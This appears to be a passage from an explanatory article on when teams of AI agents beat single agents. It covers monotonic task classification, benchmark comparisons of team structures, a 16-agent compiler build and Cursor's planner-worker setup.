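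The 120 failures are weaker evidence than 120 independent failures would be. They cover only 12 combinations of task and model, and Ju used the models' least random setting, so the ten repetitions of each combination may have been nearly identical. The agents also had no way to find out what the others were requesting. They clearly needed some way to stay within the limit, but instead of using an orchestrator, they might have succeeded by taking turns and reading earlier requests, as in Dochkina's sequential protocol.

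### How many workplace tasks are monotonic

To estimate how common monotonic tasks are, Ju went through 65 team workflows from a standard catalogue of business processes and asked five questions about each:

1. Do the parts draw on a shared pool?
2. Do the agents have to make sure that something is absent?
3. Can one agent's output make another's earlier output wrong?
4. Does correctness depend on the specific content of another agent's output?
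5. Do the outputs always combine into a valid whole?

A yes to any of the first four questions, or a no to the last, counts against dividing a task. Ju classified 48 of the 65 workflows (74 per cent) as monotonic, including nine that needed only the right order. The other 17 all involved dividing up something finite, such as money, staff or stock.

Ju then had GPT-4.1 mini classify 13,417 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. The model labelled 42 per cent of the tasks as monotonic, with shares ranging from 32 per cent in management to 52 per cent in the sciences. It had earlier agreed with Ju on about 95 per cent of the workflows, and all its errors overstated the need for coordination. That agreement shows that the model applied Ju's criteria consistently, but it doesn't establish that the criteria were right. O*NET also describes what one worker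 does, so the labels depend on the model's assumptions about how several agents would share the job.

If these estimates are roughly correct, coordinating every task is wasteful. Suppose a company has 100 tasks that each cost 1 unit without coordination and 3 units with it, and only 26 of them need coordination. Coordinating all 100 costs 300 units. Coordinating only the 26 costs 74 + 3 × 26 = 152 units, so 49 per cent of the 300 is avoidable. Using the token costs from the simulation, Ju puts the avoidable share at 42 to 57 per cent for the workflows and 24 to 32 per cent for the O*NET tasks.

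Those are upper limits, because few organisations coordinate everything equally. They also count only correctness, although coordination can make work faster or more consistent in style. Leaving out necessary coordination is worse than adding unnecessary coordination, because it produces wrong results rather than just wasting money.

A designer can sometimes change whether a task is monotonic. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under different assumptions, three changed type. One stopped being monotonic once reviewers could reject earlier work. The other two became monotonic once each region or division received its share of the pool in advance. Partitioning the pool this way, like giving robots territories with separate queues, can leave one part short while another has resources to spare.

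### Teams compared with a single agent

Ju's simulation checked only whether results were valid, but a team can also do a job correctly and badly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, measured how often teams and single agents succeeded. (This is not the team behind TeamBench.) They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied the model and the way agents worked together. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five structures gave 260 configurations, since one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. A longer version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the structures. Besides the single agent, they were:

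- Independent: three agents work alone, and their outputs go into one answer without any checking.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they return.
- Decentralised: three agents discuss the problem over three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly.

The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks, leaving out the hybrid.

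| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could follow news about a company, another read its official filings, and a third assess its operations. Centralised teams solved 81 per cent more of these questions than single agents did.

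The technology news site The Decoder explains that each crafting step in the video game Minecraft changes the inventory that later steps depend on. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves: look up the recipe, lay out the stone, and craft the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Teams solved 39 to 70 per cent fewer of these tasks than single agents, depending on how the team was structured.

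An orchestrator raised success by 6 to 11 percentage points over independent agents on all five benchmarks in the table, but lowered it from 35 to 28 per cent on a sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks. Compared with agents that discussed the problem freely, teams with an orchestrator did 1 or 2 points better on two benchmarks in the table and 3 to 5 points worse on the other three. Much of the benefit may therefore come from agents seeing and checking one another's work, which doesn't require an orchestrator. The differences on software repairs and command-line tasks are uncertain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

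The computing budgets were also less equal than the design suggests. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, whereas three agents with three steps in each of three rounds could take 27. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate, but Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents, so the teams must have used more tokens. A smaller total budget therefore can't explain why teams did badly at crafting, but extra computation may explain part of their success in finance. A Stanford study covered in The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* likewise attributes most of teams' apparent advantage to extra computing, with some exceptions.

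### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used two measures that give very different impressions of how mistakes spread through a team. The first uses the records of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent.

This doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The second measure compares failed tasks directly:

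error ratio = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks overall and single agents failed 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Kim and colleagues give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. The larger figures also didn't predict success by themselves once the analysis controlled for other factors.

Checking did reduce particular kinds of mistakes. The rate at which agents failed to use facts they had already established was 24.1 per cent in independent teams, which was within the range for single agents, 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. However, agents in hybrid teams, which had the most complex arrangements, misunderstood messages or got in each other's way at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

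### When one agent is already good enough

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When one agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, adding more agents rarely improved the result. This rule was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

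The office tasks are an exception, because single agents solved 63 per cent of them and decentralised teams still did slightly better. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents averaged below 45 per cent on three benchmarks, but teams made large gains only in finance.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on web research.

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
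|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41% |

The three models scored the same on a general index of ability, so the gain depended on how well each one did this task alone. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a single agent is presumably now enough for more of these benchmarks. But developers also give better models harder tasks, and a team may still help with those.

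Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data, and it correctly predicted the best structure for 87 per cent of configurations it had not been fitted to. For the three newer AI models, it predicted each time that the hybrid would be best, and the hybrid never was. A developer with a new AI model would do better to try a single agent first and measure its success rate.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

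The kind of problem a team faces can change during a project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but on the processors used in most PCs it relies on an existing compiler, GCC, for one start-up stage.

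The team had no orchestrator. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by writing a small text file, called a lock. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the lock. The agents thus divided the work themselves, one task at a time, although Carlini assigned a few of them fixed roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

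Splitting work on the compiler among 16 agents worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents no longer helped. The method for sharing work had not changed, but it depended on a supply of separate failures, and the project's own progress had caused a distribution shift from many separate failures to a single large task.

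Carlini solved the problem by splitting the task again:

1. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, which was known to work, and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel ran, the selected files were not the problem.
3. If it didn't, the program recompiled some of the selected files with GCC to narrow down the search.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 files trigger bugs and each agent gets 100 files at random. Each agent then has one faulty file on average, and any other agent has only a one in ten chance of getting the same one. The agents could therefore fix different bugs at the same time.

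The split was not perfect. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, and finding those pairs required another technique. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules, a form of regimentation, to block such changes, but this didn't fully solve the problem.

Carlini didn't compare the team with a single agent or with a team under an orchestrator, so the gain from using 16 agents is unknown. Controlled tests on smaller programming jobs have been less encouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports on CooperBench, a 2026 study in which two agents sharing the work did worse than one. In Kim and colleagues' tests, every kind of team did slightly or clearly worse than a single agent on software repairs.

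### From self-coordination to planners and workers

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes how the developers of the coding tool Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Their first instinct was that planning ahead would be too rigid, so they let the agents organise themselves. They later switched to assigning the agents' work.

Cursor first had agents of equal standing coordinate through locks. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of Cursor's approach, 20 agents then did only as much work as two or three would have, because agents waited for locks, forgot to release them, or failed while holding them. This coordination method wasted 85 to 90 per cent of the agents' capacity.

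The developers then let agents read freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the files had changed since the agent read them. This was less fragile, but agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for finishing a large piece of work.

In the final structure, as the programmer Willison (2026) summarises it in a blog post, planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Carlini's agents worked without planners, perhaps because the failing tests already served as a list of separate tasks.

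In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Lin reports that the system ran continuously for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to an experimental web browser. The developers expected flaws in the code and didn't intend the browser for outside use, so the project is better evidence that assigned work kept the agents productive than that the software was good.

More control didn't always help. Cursor's developers also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, the integrator "created more bottlenecks than it solved", and the workers could handle the conflicts themselves.
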